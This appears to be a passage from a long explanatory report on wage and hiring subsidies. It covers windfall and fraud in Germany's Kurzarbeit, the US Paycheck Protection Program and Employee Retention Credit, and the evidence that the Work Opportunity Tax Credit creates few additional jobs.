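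Some of the spread is real, because the German government had relaxed its entry rules before the firms in Kagerl's study applied. But the studies also measure different things. Bossler and colleagues count support as deadweight whenever it did not save a job, even if the job was lost anyway, whereas windfall in the strict sense covers only jobs that were never at risk. They also cite Balleer and others (2016), who found that German short-time work saved jobs where firms qualified under standing rules, but that the extra, discretionary loosening during the financial crisis saved none.

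### Why a gamed scheme can still be worth having

The share of workers who were secretly working can't be added to the share of windfall to get total waste, because the two overlap in ways that no one has measured. If a prosperous firm claims for staff who are still working, it commits fraud on jobs that were safe anyway, and a comparison study would count those jobs as windfall too. But a small manufacturer with a few weeks of cash left might claim for ten people, keep them working to finish an order, and survive because of the money. Its claim would be just as fraudulent, but the ten jobs would not be windfall because the subsidy saved them.

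Suppose a scheme pays £6,000 for each of 1,000 jobs, and 100 of those jobs would otherwise have gone. It costs £6 million, or £60,000 per job saved. Suppose also that 200 of the 1,000 claims were false. If none of those 200 jobs was in danger, perfect enforcement would cut the bill to £4.8 million and the cost per job saved to £48,000. If false claims saved jobs at the same rate as honest ones, 20 of the 100 saved jobs would be lost too, and the cost per job saved would stay at £60,000. Enforcement in this example therefore cuts the cost per job saved by a fifth at best. The cost is so much higher than the £6,000 subsidy because most of the money is windfall, paid for jobs that would have survived anyway, and most of that windfall goes to firms that claimed correctly.

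Whether £60,000 is too much depends on what a lost job costs the treasury, the firm and the worker. During lockdown, the British scheme also replaced the wages of people whose workplaces the government had shut, which was one of its purposes. That can justify paying to support someone whose job was never at risk, but not paying a firm whose staff never stopped working.

Misuse can also do harm that the calculations leave out, by giving firms that cheat an advantage over their competitors and by burdening workers who have little room to object. In Germany, workers with low incomes and little education were more likely to be on Kurzarbeit, so more of them faced employers who wanted full effort for reduced pay. Among those on the scheme, Bossler and colleagues found no clear pattern by type of worker, though younger people and graduates reported extra hours somewhat more often. The researchers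 call for stricter application of the rules, but acknowledge that nobody knows whether this would also lead to the loss of some jobs that the scheme saves.

### When the downturn does not end

The case for short-time work depends on the work coming back. In late 2012, when the euro crisis looked dangerous, the German government doubled the maximum duration of Kurzarbeit from six months to twelve at a few days' notice. Firms that had started by May had just used up their six months and could not continue, while those that had started in June or later could continue for up to twelve. *Impulse für Konjunktur und Transformation statt Verlängerung von Kurzarbeit* (Fitzenberger, Kagerl and Wolter, 2024) reports that Brinkmann and others (2024) compared the two groups and found that the extra months made no detectable difference to whether people were employed over the next four years. Wages grew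 about five percentage points more at the firms with the longer entitlement, which Fitzenberger and colleagues interpret as employers passing on a windfall to their staff.

The euro crisis soon eased and the German economy boomed, so the slump the extension was meant for never came. The extension might have looked better in a worse year. Even so, in December 2024 the three economists used the result to advise the government against doubling the maximum again, from 12 months to 24. German industry had been shrinking for five years, under pressure from energy prices and Chinese competitors, and they doubted that the lost work would return. They argued that in such a case Kurzarbeit keeps people in jobs that have no future and delays their move to other jobs. They preferred to tie long spells on Kurzarbeit to training, which only about 5% of workers on the scheme had received in the summer and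 autumn of 2020.

The government went ahead with the extension for 2025. A year later it drafted a regulation to keep the 24-month maximum until the end of 2026, and the IAB (2026) again submitted a statement on it.

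## How were the American payroll retention programmes exploited?

The United States had no national scheme like Kurzarbeit when the pandemic began. About half the states could top up the pay of workers on reduced hours through unemployment insurance, but few employers signed up. Congress instead paid firms to maintain their payrolls. In March 2020 it created the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent small firms about $800 billion and forgave almost all of it, and the Employee Retention Credit, which had paid employers about $283 billion through the payroll tax system by June 2025. Most of this money came with no requirement that anyone stop working, so employers had little need to conceal that their staff were working, as some British firms did under furlough. People exploited the programmes by inventing employees, inflating payrolls and claiming for firms that did not qualify. In the loan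 programme, far more money went lawfully to firms that would have kept their staff anyway than went to fraudulent claims.

### A loan that became a grant

Firms applied for Paycheck Protection loans through banks or online lenders, and the Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, guaranteed the loans. A firm could borrow 2.5 times its average monthly payroll, up to $10 million, counting at most $100,000 a year for each employee. A café with eight employees each earning $30,000 a year had a monthly payroll of $20,000, so it could borrow $50,000. In most industries, a firm had to have fewer than 500 employees. In 2020 it only had to attest that the pandemic had affected it substantially.

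To avoid repaying the loan, the café then had to spend at least 60% of it on payroll and the rest on payroll, rent, utilities or mortgage payments, over a period of 8 to 24 weeks that it could choose (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022, *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program*). It also had to keep its average number of full-time-equivalent staff at the pre-crisis level and wages at no less than 75% of what they had been. The loan had a built-in clawback, since a firm that missed these conditions had to repay at least some of the money.

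The spending rule was easy to satisfy. The café had to spend 60% of its loan, or $30,000, on wages over 24 weeks. Its usual wage bill for that period was about $111,000, so it could meet the rule while paying only 27% of that. The headcount rule was stricter on paper, but Congress loosened the conditions in June 2020, after most firms had borrowed. A firm could let staff go in the spring and still have the whole loan forgiven if it restored its headcount and wages by the end of the year. Another exemption covered firms that could document in good faith that pandemic restrictions prevented a return to full activity. By late 2021 borrowers had applied for forgiveness on 94% of the 2020 loans, and the SBA had approved nearly all of those applications.

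Firms that used these exemptions broke no rule, because Congress had changed the condition from one about keeping people employed through the crisis to one about headcount in December.

### Invented and inflated payrolls

The best evidence of fraud comes from three finance researchers at the University of Texas. Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, searched the public records of more than ten million loans for signs of false reporting. (Griffin also owns a firm that investigates financial fraud, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.)

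One of their tests estimates the pay a borrower reported from the size of the loan. The loan equals 2.5 months of payroll, so multiplying it by 4.8 and dividing by the number of jobs gives the yearly pay per employee. A loan of $20,833 for one job implies a salary of $100,000, the most the programme would count. The researchers flagged a loan if the implied pay was more than three times the average for that industry in that metropolitan area. They could apply this test only where the average was below $33,333, because pay above $100,000 did not increase the loan. In those cases they flagged 47.8% of loans from fintech lenders, which lend mainly online, and 10.2% of loans from traditional banks.

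Four people at one modest house in suburban Chicago each received $20,833. Their applications described two as equipment manufacturers, one as a car repairer and one as a nail salon worker, although average pay in those industries locally was between $25,000 and $46,000. Photographs of the property showed no sign of the businesses, and the nail technician did not appear to have a licence.

Another test compares what the same borrowers reported to two programmes. In 2020 the SBA also gave out advances on disaster loans, worth $1,000 per employee up to $10,000, which recipients never had to repay. Claiming more employees raised the advance directly, but it raised a Paycheck Protection loan only if the applicant also claimed more pay. Griffin and his co-authors matched the two sets of records by business name and postcode, and found that the most common mismatch was a difference of nine jobs.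 These applicants had claimed ten employees for the advance, enough to get the maximum, and one for the loan.

Some mismatches must be honest, because a firm might count part-timers on one form and leave them out on the other. But honest mistakes should go in both directions about equally often. The advance application listed at least three more jobs than the loan application in 8.2% of matched cases, while the loan application listed at least three more in only 3.6%. Among fintech borrowers, 12.6% listed exactly nine more jobs on the advance application, compared with 0.5% of bank borrowers. This is direct evidence only of lying on the advance application, but the researchers infer that people who lied on one form were likely to lie on the other. In support of this, loans with implausibly high pay had about 14 times the odds of also showing a job mismatch. Applicants padded their headcount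 in the programme that paid a flat sum for each person, which fits the earlier point about payments per head.

The remaining two tests check for companies that may not have existed. The researchers flagged 4.8% of loans to corporations and limited companies because the firm was missing from state registers, had already dissolved, or had registered after the cutoff of 15 February 2020. They also flagged separate loans to the same residential address. Fourteen companies at one house received loans, each claiming ten jobs, and 13 of them had registered only shortly before.

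In testimony to a House subcommittee, Griffin (2022) estimated that 1.41 million loans worth $64.2 billion were questionable, about 12% of all the loans and 8% of the money. This was down from 1.8 million loans and $76 billion in the 2021 draft. A slightly wider set of tests, which included comparing the number of loans in each county with official counts of businesses, raised the figure to $117.3 billion. Many counties had more loans than businesses. In downtown Chicago, lenders had made 938 loans for "miscellaneous crop farming", each for $20,000.

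Griffin told the subcommittee that a flag is grounds for suspicion, not proof. ECONorthwest, an economic consultancy, argued that the tests have measurement problems that affect fintech loans more than bank loans, and warned against reading the results as fraud rates. That caution about the totals is reasonable, but measurement problems do less to explain why two large fintech lenders, Square and Intuit, had some of the lowest rates of flagged loans, or why borrowers with flagged loans were more likely to have felony records. The totals could also be too low, because a real restaurant that overstated its payroll by 30% would probably pass all four tests.

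Lenders had little reason to check applications closely, because the government guaranteed the loans and paid a processing fee on each. The four largest fintech lenders earned roughly a billion dollars apiece in fees. Haste in the first weeks explains little of the problem, since suspicious loans were four times as common in May 2021 as at the start. According to Griffin, the SBA was forgiving over 90% of the suspicious loans, and prosecutors had pursued fewer than one in 10,000 of them by mid-2022. *Screen Now, Save Later?* (Aman-Rana, Gingerich and Sukhtankar, 2023) found that requiring more documents for 2021 loans above $150,000 reduced fraud without placing an undue burden on borrowers.

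### What each saved job cost

Autor and his co-authors estimated how many jobs the loans saved using payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for more than 26 million American workers. They compared firms with 401–500 employees, most of which could borrow, with firms with 501–600, most of which could not. Employment fell in parallel in both groups at the start of the crisis. About a month after the programme began, it had fallen by roughly 4% less at the smaller firms. The gap was under 2% by July and had disappeared by September.

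From this they estimate that the 2020 loans saved 1.98 million job-years (a job-year is one person employed for one year). The loans totalled $510 billion, or $258,000 per job-year saved. The average saved job paid about $58,200 a year including benefits.

Results for firms near 500 employees may not apply to small businesses such as cafés and hairdressers, which had less cash to fall back on. The researchers compared firms with fewer than 50 employees that got loans early with similarly sized firms that were still waiting. Five weeks after approval, employment was about 12% higher at the firms with loans, and about two thirds of the difference came from firms that stayed open or reopened. Including these larger effects raises the total to 3 million job-years and lowers the cost to $169,000 per job-year. Even this estimate assumes that the benefit faded smoothly until June 2021, which the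 researchers call generous.

On these estimates, between 23% and 34% of the money paid for jobs that would otherwise have disappeared. The other 66–77% went to owners, creditors and suppliers. Much of that share was a windfall for firms that would have met their payroll without help, though some of it paid landlords and suppliers who would otherwise have gone unpaid. Congress then increased the windfall by letting firms deduct the expenses they had paid with tax-free loan money, which cost about $100 billion in lost tax.

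Other estimates of the cost per job vary widely. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2024) cites $377,000 from Chetty and others and, as a contrast to the rest, $28,000 from Faulkender, Jackman and Miran. Neither loan timing nor the size limit settles the question, because comparisons based on timing cover only the early weeks, before most firms had borrowed, and those based on the size limit provide little evidence about small firms.

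Fraud explains little of the cost per job-year. If all $64.2 billion of suspicious loans were fraudulent and saved no jobs, removing that 8% of the lending would lower the cost from $258,000 to about $237,000. Removing the 15% that the wider tests flagged would lower it to about $220,000. These reductions are probably too large for the 2020 loans, because suspicious loans were rarer then than in 2021.

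The last round of loans, in 2021, had a tighter entry rule that required firms taking a second loan to show a significant loss of revenue, but Autor and colleagues found no effect of those loans on employment. They suspect the money came too late, when the recovery was well under way. They still think Congress was right to put speed first in 2020, because it had no administrative system that could have targeted help quickly.

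### Did firms shrink to fit the size limit?

A limit of 500 employees gives a firm with 510 a strong reason to report 499. Autor and colleagues do not report firms crowding just below the limit, but the public loan records would be a poor place to look for this, because the SBA recorded every borrower with more than 500 employees as having 500. Borrowers generally reported their average headcount for 2019, so a firm with 510 employees would have had to misreport its size to qualify, even if it had dismissed ten people in April 2020.

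There is some evidence that borrowers adjusted other numbers. Flagged loans became sharply more common as implied pay approached $100,000 per employee, particularly at fintech lenders, which suggests that people inventing a payroll picked the highest salary the programme would cover. Because the baseline period was in the past, borrowers could no longer change how many people they had employed then, but they could still report false figures for it.

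### A credit employers could claim years later

Employers claimed the Employee Retention Credit against the payroll taxes they report every quarter to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The credit was refundable, so if it exceeded the tax an employer owed, the IRS paid the difference in cash. It was worth up to $5,000 per employee for 2020 and up to $7,000 per employee for each of the first three quarters of 2021, a maximum of $26,000 in all. An employer with 40 eligible staff could receive just over $1 million.

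An employer qualified for the Employee Retention Credit if a government order had fully or partly suspended its business, or if its revenue had fallen far enough from the same quarter of 2019. Revenue had to be down by more than 50% for 2020 and more than 20% for 2021. Congress at first barred firms with Paycheck Protection loans from claiming the credit. In December 2020 it lifted the ban retroactively, but a firm could not count the same wages for both programmes.

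The rules here also depended on employer size. Originally, an employer that had averaged 100 or fewer full-time employees in 2019 could claim on the wages of all its staff, whether or not they were working. A larger employer could claim only for people it was paying not to work. If everyone was at work and earned enough to reach the maximum for 2020, an employer with 100 staff could receive $500,000, while one with 101 would receive nothing. Congress raised the limit to 500 for 2021. As with the loans, employers could not get under the limit by cutting staff, because the count came from 2019.

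Employers that had missed the credit on their original return could claim it on an amended one. *COVID-19 Relief* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that amended returns made up about 86% of the nearly 5 million claims the IRS had processed by June 2025. About 83% of the money, roughly $235 billion, went out in 2022 or later, when unemployment was already back to its pre-pandemic level.

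A dentist who first heard of the credit in 2023 could claim it for wages paid in 2021. The dentist had kept the staff without expecting the money, so the whole payment was a windfall, even if every figure on the return was correct. Other late payments went to employers who had filed early and waited, or who may have kept people on because they were counting on a refund. GAO does not estimate how many jobs the credit saved.

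### Paid promoters and the 2023 halt

Many employers heard of the credit from promoters, firms that offered to prepare a claim in return for a share of the refund. At an illustrative fee of 20%, a promoter would earn about $200,000 from the $1 million claim above. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers, blames the complicated rules, the size of the payments and the lack of regulation of tax preparers (*Protect Taxpayer Rights in Employee Retention Credit Claims*, 2024).

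The wording of the law helped promoters. Congress had not defined "suspended" or "order", and states, counties and cities had issued thousands of different restrictions that no one had compiled. The IRS could have asked employers to state on the form which ground they were claiming under, but it did not. Most shutdown orders had ended by the third quarter of 2021, for example, so a claim of suspension for that quarter would have stood out.

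Employers also risked little by filing a wrong claim. Until July 2025, the IRS could charge a penalty of 20% of the excess on an erroneous refund claim for income tax but not for employment tax. According to IRS officials, an employer whose false claim they caught before payment would probably lose only the claim, and promoters may have sold the credit on that basis. If the promoter took its fee only from a successful refund, filing cost the employer almost nothing, so the employer could expect to gain from a false claim at almost any detection rate, as under British furlough. The new penalty helps only a little. An employer that loses the refund and pays a further 20% when caught still expects to gain unless the IRS detects more than 83% of such claims. This calculation leaves out prosecution and the employer's conscience, and many employers who filed wrong claims believed their promoter.

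Amended employment tax returns rose from about 565,000 in the 2021 fiscal year to 2.5 million in 2023, mostly because of the Employee Retention Credit. Employers could file them only on paper until mid-2024, and IRS staff had to key in or scan the data before analysing it. The agency began warning employers about promoters in October 2022, but did not include the promoters' schemes in its own risk assessment documents until September 2024.

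By the end of June 2023 the IRS had paid out roughly $220 billion of the $283 billion. On 14 September it stopped processing new claims, and it then built a statistical model to sort the backlog by risk. It had said it would still process claims that arrived before the halt, but it processed almost none of them between that autumn and the following spring.

Much of the harm fell on employers with valid claims. In October 2024 about 1.2 million claims were still waiting, many for more than a year, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service (2025) reported that the delay was harming eligible businesses that needed the money to pay their expenses. The average processing time rose from 71 days in 2022 to 546 days in early 2025. The IRS told GAO that by the end of 2025 it had closed every claim except those under examination or appeal.

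### How many credit claims were wrong?

Nobody knows how much of the Employee Retention Credit was paid improperly, because the IRS has never produced the estimate that the law required. In February 2022 it concluded that the credit was susceptible to significant improper payments, a term that covers honest mistakes and underpayments as well as fraud. That finding should have led to an estimate of the error rate and an analysis of its causes. The Treasury argued in August 2022 that the pandemic programmes would end too soon for an estimate to be much use, yet the IRS paid about $183 billion in credits after that fiscal year. In 2026 GAO recommended that the IRS still make an estimate. The IRS refused, arguing that a statistically valid one would cost more than it was worth and come years too late.

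When the IRS halted processing in 2023, it cited reports from tax professionals that 95% or more of recent claims were likely to be ineligible. California Insider's *IRS's Top Problem Is Unpaid COVID Relief for 1 Million Businesses* reported that the Taxpayer Advocate Service objected to this as "anecdotal information" whose basis was unclear. The article describes the 95% as possibly fraudulent, but an employer can file an ineligible claim without committing fraud, by misreading a vague rule or trusting a promoter who misreads it.

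The review during the halt produced better figures. In June 2024 the IRS said it had analysed more than 1 million claims worth over $86 billion. Between 10% and 20% were in the highest-risk group, with clear signs of error, another 60–70% showed an "unacceptable level of risk", and the remaining 10–30% had lower risk. The middle group needed more checking, and some of its claims were presumably valid. These are shares of claims, not dollars, and employers filed this batch amid aggressive marketing. Applying the shares to the whole $283 billion would probably overstate the errors, because more of the earlier claims came from employers who had found the credit themselves.

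IRS examinations are also a poor guide to the average claim. One IRS division found something to change in 99% of the unpaid claims it examined in the 2023 fiscal year and 94% the year after, but staff had selected those claims because they were large or looked doubtful. By April 2025 the IRS had denied, reversed or recovered about 214,000 claims, roughly 4% of the total. That share is close to a minimum for the error rate, because it covers only errors that the agency found and acted on.

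Recovery has been modest. Two voluntary disclosure programmes let employers repay 80% of the money they should not have received, or 85% in the second programme, and keep the rest. These led to assessments of nearly $1 billion. Employers asked to withdraw another $829 million of claims. By February 2025, criminal investigators had opened 545 cases involving more than $5.6 billion and had secured 38 convictions.

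### GAO's six lessons

GAO draws two lessons from the way Congress designed the credit and four from the way the IRS ran it.

| Lesson | What happened |
|---|---|
| Payroll taxes can deliver relief, with benefits and drawbacks | Employers with no income tax bill, such as charities and start-ups, could claim, but the IRS had few systems for payroll tax credits |
| Some design choices made the credit complex and raised the risk of improper payments | Congress left key terms vague and changed the rules retroactively |
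| The IRS needed a comprehensive plan for managing risk | It had not fully acted on GAO's 2022 advice when the surge of doubtful claims came |
| The IRS should have collected more information on eligibility | Employers did not have to state a fall in revenue or name a shutdown order |
| Manual processing of amended returns held back enforcement | Paper forms delayed the analysis that could have exposed promoters |
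| The IRS needed to communicate more promptly and consistently | Employers could not find out when it would decide their claims |

Asking employers to show on the return how they qualified looks like the cheapest improvement. IRS officials doubted that it would have helped much and worried about handling the extra data. GAO answers that adding lines to a form would probably have cost less than halting the programme and building a risk model, and notes that the IRS revised its main payroll form in about three months in 2020. Employers could still have lied, but they would have had to invent a specific revenue figure or government order, which the IRS could have compared with other records. According to the IRS's own lawyers, vague rules also kept some cautious employers who qualified from claiming.

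Some payroll companies file one combined return for thousands of clients, and not all of them attached the required list of who was claiming what. Without that list, the IRS could not tell whether a $100 million claim came from one employer or from hundreds. The IRS rated $10 billion of the claims from one type of payroll company as very high risk.

The overlap between the two programmes was even harder to police. About 1 million employers used both, and for 89% of them the periods overlapped in at least one quarter. This was allowed if the employer used wages from different weeks for each programme, but the IRS could not tell whether an employer had done so without an examination. Its filter for original returns flagged 96,653 employers as possible double claimants, and the IRS examined 652 of them.

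### Records could have exposed most of these claims

British furlough claims were often false because employees worked while furloughed, which tax records did not show. False American claims mostly misstated whether a firm existed, how large its payroll was, whether its revenue had fallen or whether a government order had closed it. Officials can check all but the last of these, at least roughly, against company registers, payroll tax returns and income tax returns. Griffin and his colleagues did much of their work using only public data. Officials could have done similar checks before paying, but the SBA and the IRS did not agree to share loan data until September 2020, and the SBA left most checks to lenders who earned a fee for each approval.

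Britain's early rule that employers and employees already had to be in the tax records would probably have stopped most of the 14 companies in the Chicago house. One rule in the American programmes raised the problem Britain had with employers claiming for staff who were still working. It let larger employers claim the retention credit only for staff they were paying not to work. An employer that broke this rule by claiming for working staff would still have filed an accurate payroll record.

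## Do hiring credits and empowerment zones pay for jobs that would exist anyway?

American hiring credits have mostly paid for people whom employers would have hired anyway. A study of the main federal credit in Wisconsin put this windfall share at about 97%, and estimates for the credit's predecessor start at 70%. The evidence on credits for poor districts is more mixed. A French credit of 2009 created jobs, but under conditions that few hiring credits meet. Claims for nonexistent workers are less of a worry here than in the pandemic programmes, because a state agency usually confirms that each person qualifies.

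### How an employer gets the Work Opportunity credit

The Work Opportunity Tax Credit paid American employers part of a new employee's first-year wages if the employee belonged to one of ten groups that often struggle to find work. In 2022 it covered about 2.5 million hires, or 4% of all new hires. Congress created the credit in 1996, let it expire on 31 December 2025, and had not revived it by mid-November 2026.

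The eligible groups include some veterans, people convicted of a felony or released from prison in the past year, recipients of cash welfare, and people who have been unemployed for at least 27 weeks. About two thirds of subsidised hires qualify through SNAP, the federal food aid programme. To qualify this way, workers must be aged 18 to 39 and their family must have received food aid for at least three of the previous five months.

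Under the IRS rules, the size of the credit depends on how many hours the person works. An employer gets nothing for someone who works fewer than 120 hours, 25% of wages for someone who works at least 120 but fewer than 400, and 40% for someone who works 400 or more. For most groups only the first $6,000 of wages count, so the maximum is $2,400. If a cashier earns $9 an hour, the shop gets nothing if she leaves after 100 hours, $675 if she leaves after 300, and $1,440 if she leaves after 400. It reaches the full $2,400 after about 667 hours, or 17 weeks of full-time work.

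To claim the credit, the employer and the applicant fill in a form on or before the day of the job offer, stating why the applicant might qualify, and sign it under penalty of perjury. The employer sends it to a state agency within 28 days of the start date, and the agency certifies or rejects the hire. In three states with detailed records, the median wait for certification was 119 days, so the employer had usually hired the person, and often seen them leave, before it knew whether it would get the credit.

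Congress has let the credit lapse at least six times, according to TaxProf Blog, while its yearly cost has grown from $135 million in 1997 to more than $2 billion. During a lapse, states may review applications but not certify anyone, according to the D.C. Department of Employment Services' *Work Opportunity Tax Credit* notice. Congress has often renewed the credit retroactively after past lapses. In a letter published in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber, Others Urge Congress to Extend the Work Opportunity Tax Credit* (2026), more than 470 business organisations ask Congress to renew it retroactively from 1 January 2026 and raise the rate from 40% to 50%.

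Renewal on those terms would pay for hires that employers made when no credit existed. The letter defends this by saying that employers expected Congress to renew the credit and kept hiring eligible people in the meantime. That would be a good argument if those employers would otherwise have hired somebody else.

### What happened in Wisconsin

In their 2025 working paper *Hiring Subsidies for the Disadvantaged*, Jain, Mommaerts and Weaver tested whether employers hire differently because of the credit. They linked two decades of Wisconsin records on earnings, food aid, welfare and criminal convictions with about 800,000 applications for the credit.

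The researchers compared people who differ in little except whether hiring them earns an employer the credit. A food-aid recipient aged 39 qualifies and one aged 41 doesn't, and employers have no other obvious reason to prefer the younger one. The researchers also studied the age cutoff of 24 that applied to this group until 2007. They looked at what happened when Wisconsin let employers file applications online, and at individual firms before and after they first applied.

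| What changed | Whom the researchers compared | Effect on subsidised employment | Effect on hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2007 food-aid recipients aged 25–39 became eligible | Recipients just inside and just outside the new age range | 2.1 percentage points more likely to be in a subsidised job | None detectable |
| A recipient passes the age limit | Recipients just below and just above it, 1998–2019 | 1 percentage point more likely to be in a subsidised job below the limit | None detectable |
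| Online filing began in June 2017 | Recipients just under 40 and those slightly over | Certifications in the state rose from 8,000 to 12,000 a quarter | None detectable |
| A firm applied for the first time | Its hires just under and just over 40, set against firms that had not yet applied | A sharp and lasting rise in credits for the younger group | None detectable |

Supporters of the credit often blame the paperwork for its weak results. When Wisconsin cut the paperwork through online filing, employers collected 50% more credits, but food-aid recipients were no more likely to find work.

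Combining the comparisons of workers, Jain and her co-authors estimate that eligibility raised a person's chance of starting a new job in a given quarter by 0.07 percentage points. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and they can rule out an effect larger than about 0.2 points. Eligible people earned $1.21 less per quarter, also indistinguishable from zero, so the credit did not reach them as higher pay either. Cappelli (2011), in *Assessing the WOTC*, argued that the credit leads employers to hire applicants they would otherwise pass over, and so breaks a cycle in which people can't get work because they have never had any. The Wisconsin researchers found no effect on benefit receipt or criminal convictions, which should have changed if the credit had broken that cycle.

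Dividing the effect of eligibility on all hiring by its effect on subsidised hiring gives the share of subsidised hires that are additional, and the rest are windfall. If eligibility makes someone one percentage point more likely to start a subsidised job but only 0.03 points more likely to start any job, then three in every hundred subsidised hires are additional and 97 would have happened anyway. The study's combined estimate of the windfall share is about 97%, which is not statistically distinguishable from 100%.

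The estimate is imprecise. The test against 100% has a *p*-value of 0.79, which implies a standard error of about ten percentage points if the errors are roughly normal, so the true windfall share could be as low as 77%.

### What an added hire costs

The formula for cost per job saved also applies to jobs added. If 97% of hires are windfall, a $2,400 credit costs $80,000 per added hire. Few claims reach $2,400, though, partly because a third of certified workers leave before they have worked 120 hours. The average credit per certified worker is $1,098, which lowers the cost to about $36,600 per added hire. At that average credit, a windfall share of 77% would lower it to about $4,800. If all the hires were windfall, the credit would add no jobs, however much was spent.

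These are costs per hire, and most of the hires are brief. The median certified worker earned about $2,600 in total from the job, though a minority who stayed much longer raise the mean to $12,500. At the central estimate, the treasury spent $36,600 for each additional job, about 14 times what the median worker earned from the job.

A study favoured by a defender of the credit also assumes a high windfall share. The head of a business coalition that lobbies for renewal told Wisconsin Watch, a non-profit newsroom, that the Wisconsin results covered only food-aid recipients and that she had more confidence in a study commissioned by Allegis Group, a staffing company. That study, by the accounting firm EY (2025), estimates that renewal would subsidise 131,000 jobs, but it assumes that more than 85% of them would exist without the credit. At 85% and the average credit, each added hire costs about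 $7,300. Making the credit permanent could cost $19 billion over ten years, according to Congressional Budget Office estimates cited in *The Work Opportunity Tax Credit Does Not Work to Increase Opportunity* (2025), a critical article from the philanthropic foundation Arnold Ventures.

The coalition's objection has some merit. Wisconsin is one state, and employers may react differently to a veteran or a former prisoner than to someone on food aid. The age comparison would also miss any effect from employers favouring everyone on food aid without checking ages, because that would help people on both sides of the cutoff equally. An earlier study, Hamersma (2008), followed about 3,500 welfare recipients between 1997 and 2002 and estimated that eligibility raised employment by 5.9 percentage points in the short run, but not in the long run. Hamersma, now an economist at Syracuse University, nevertheless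 told Wisconsin Watch that the new research makes an "ironclad case" that the programme isn't working.

### Why managers ignore a $2,400 discount

Employers in these studies knew about the credit, because they claimed it. To find out why it did not affect whom they hired, Jain and her co-authors drew a random sample of 170 Wisconsin firms that used it and applied for jobs at those with openings. Only 18% of the application forms included a question that would reveal whether the applicant qualified. Nearly half of those forms sent the applicant to the website of an outside consultant or payroll company, which often promised not to share the answers with the employer. The researchers conclude that the person choosing between candidates knows who qualifies in at most 10% of firms that use the credit.

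They then surveyed people who hire low-wage workers at firms that receive the credit but do not ask about eligibility before hiring. Of these, 68% mentioned fear of discrimination lawsuits and 38% did not want to scare off applicants. The legal worry has some basis, because the credit rewards a firm for choosing a 39-year-old on food aid over a 41-year-old, and American law forbids discrimination against workers aged 40 and over. The federal agency that enforces the law issued a formal opinion in April 2020 that screening for the credit is permissible, but many hiring managers may not know about it. In *The Limits of Targeted Hiring Subsidies*, the revised version of the paper, Jain, Mommaerts and Weaver (2026) again find no effect on hiring, earnings or how long people stay. They again point to perceived legal risk and to frictions inside firms that keep the credit from influencing whoever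 makes hiring decisions.

The signed form was supposed to prevent this, but an applicant can legally fill it in on the day of the offer, after the manager has already decided to hire. If the applicant fills it in a week later and the employer backdates it, the claim is false, but it costs the treasury the same amount and, like the legal claim, has no effect on hiring. Stricter enforcement of the date would catch only the backdated claim.

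In Wisconsin, 48 firms made half of the certified hires but 9% of all hires. About half of the 50 heaviest users were temporary staffing agencies, and most of the rest were large listed companies and fast-food franchise operators. These firms hire so many low-paid workers that they collect plenty of credits without looking for eligible people, and the cost of a consultant to handle the forms is small when spread over thousands of claims.

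Telling managers which job seekers qualify might not help everyone. In an experiment with wage vouchers in the early 1980s, Burtless (1985) found that job seekers who could offer employers a subsidy were less likely to find work than those who could not, perhaps because employers took the voucher as a sign that something was wrong with the applicant.

### The earlier credit had the same weakness

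From 1979 to 1994 the federal government ran a similar scheme, the Targeted Jobs Tax Credit. In its first years, employers could search their existing payrolls for workers who met the criteria and have them certified retroactively. This was common until September 1981, when new rules required certification on or before the first day of work. Bishop and Montgomery (1993), in *Does the Targeted Jobs Tax Credit Create Jobs at Subsidized Firms?*, found that firms of every size used the credit less after the change. Because the rules changed, they estimate the credit's effect separately for each year.

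Bishop and Montgomery used a survey of some 3,400 employers to compare employment growth at firms that hired more and fewer subsidised workers, controlling for changes in demand and other differences. They also used a statistical correction because fast-growing firms have more vacancies, and therefore more eligible recruits, even if the credit does nothing. They conclude that each subsidised hire created between 0.13 and 0.3 new jobs at the firm and that at least 70% of the credits went to workers whom the firm would have hired anyway. Firms that used the credit also hired more people under 25, so it may have changed who got some of the jobs. The maximum first-year credit was $3,000, so each new job cost $10,000 to $23,000 at that rate, unadjusted for inflation.

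Bishop and Montgomery's result is much better than the central estimate for Wisconsin, but the gap is smaller than 0.3 versus 0.03 implies, because the lower end of their range lies within the Wisconsin study's margin of error. Their study, the older of the two, compares firms that chose to use the credit with firms that did not, and its controls may not capture all the differences between them.

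GAO's *Targeted Jobs Tax Credit* (1991) was less favourable, reporting that 55% of the 60 employers it interviewed had made no special effort to recruit, hire or keep eligible workers. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Targeted Jobs Tax Credit* (1994) put the cost at nearly $300 million that year. The Office told Congress that employers had mostly established workers' eligibility after deciding to hire them, called the credit a windfall and urged Congress to end it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1994) column, the audit found that employers would have hired nearly all the subsidised workers anyway. The official in charge of the programme conceded that it had problems but asked for a more scientific study.

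Congress let the credit expire at the end of 1994. When it created the Work Opportunity credit two years later, it moved the deadline for establishing eligibility from the first day of work to the day of the job offer. This was the second time Congress had made employers establish eligibility earlier, but neither change required them to use that information when deciding whom to hire.

### Do firms dismiss people when the credit runs out?

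A credit that covers only the first $6,000 of each worker's wages gives employers a reason to churn, dismissing workers when their credit runs out and hiring new ones who qualify for another. Churning would be lawful avoidance, but it would be a worse problem than windfall because it would turn jobs that might have lasted into short ones.

Jain and her co-authors looked in the employment records of certified workers for signs of churning, or replacing workers to get more credits. If firms did this, unusually many people would leave soon after earning $6,000. Firms might also keep people just long enough to cross 120 or 400 hours. At $9 an hour, an employee who stays for the 400th hour raises the credit from about $900 to $1,440, so a firm would gain by waiting a day before letting someone go. Departures did not jump at any of these points, even among the heaviest users of the credit and the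 staffing agencies. GAO had also concluded in 2001 that employers did not appear to dismiss workers to get more credits.

This is probably because firms gain little by replacing workers to collect new credits. An employer that dismisses someone once their wages reach $6,000 gets a new credit only if the replacement also qualifies. Most recruits don't, and a manager who doesn't know which ones do can't improve the odds. If one recruit in four brings in the average credit of $1,098, replacing a worker is worth about $275 to the firm, which could easily be less than the cost of advertising the job and training someone.

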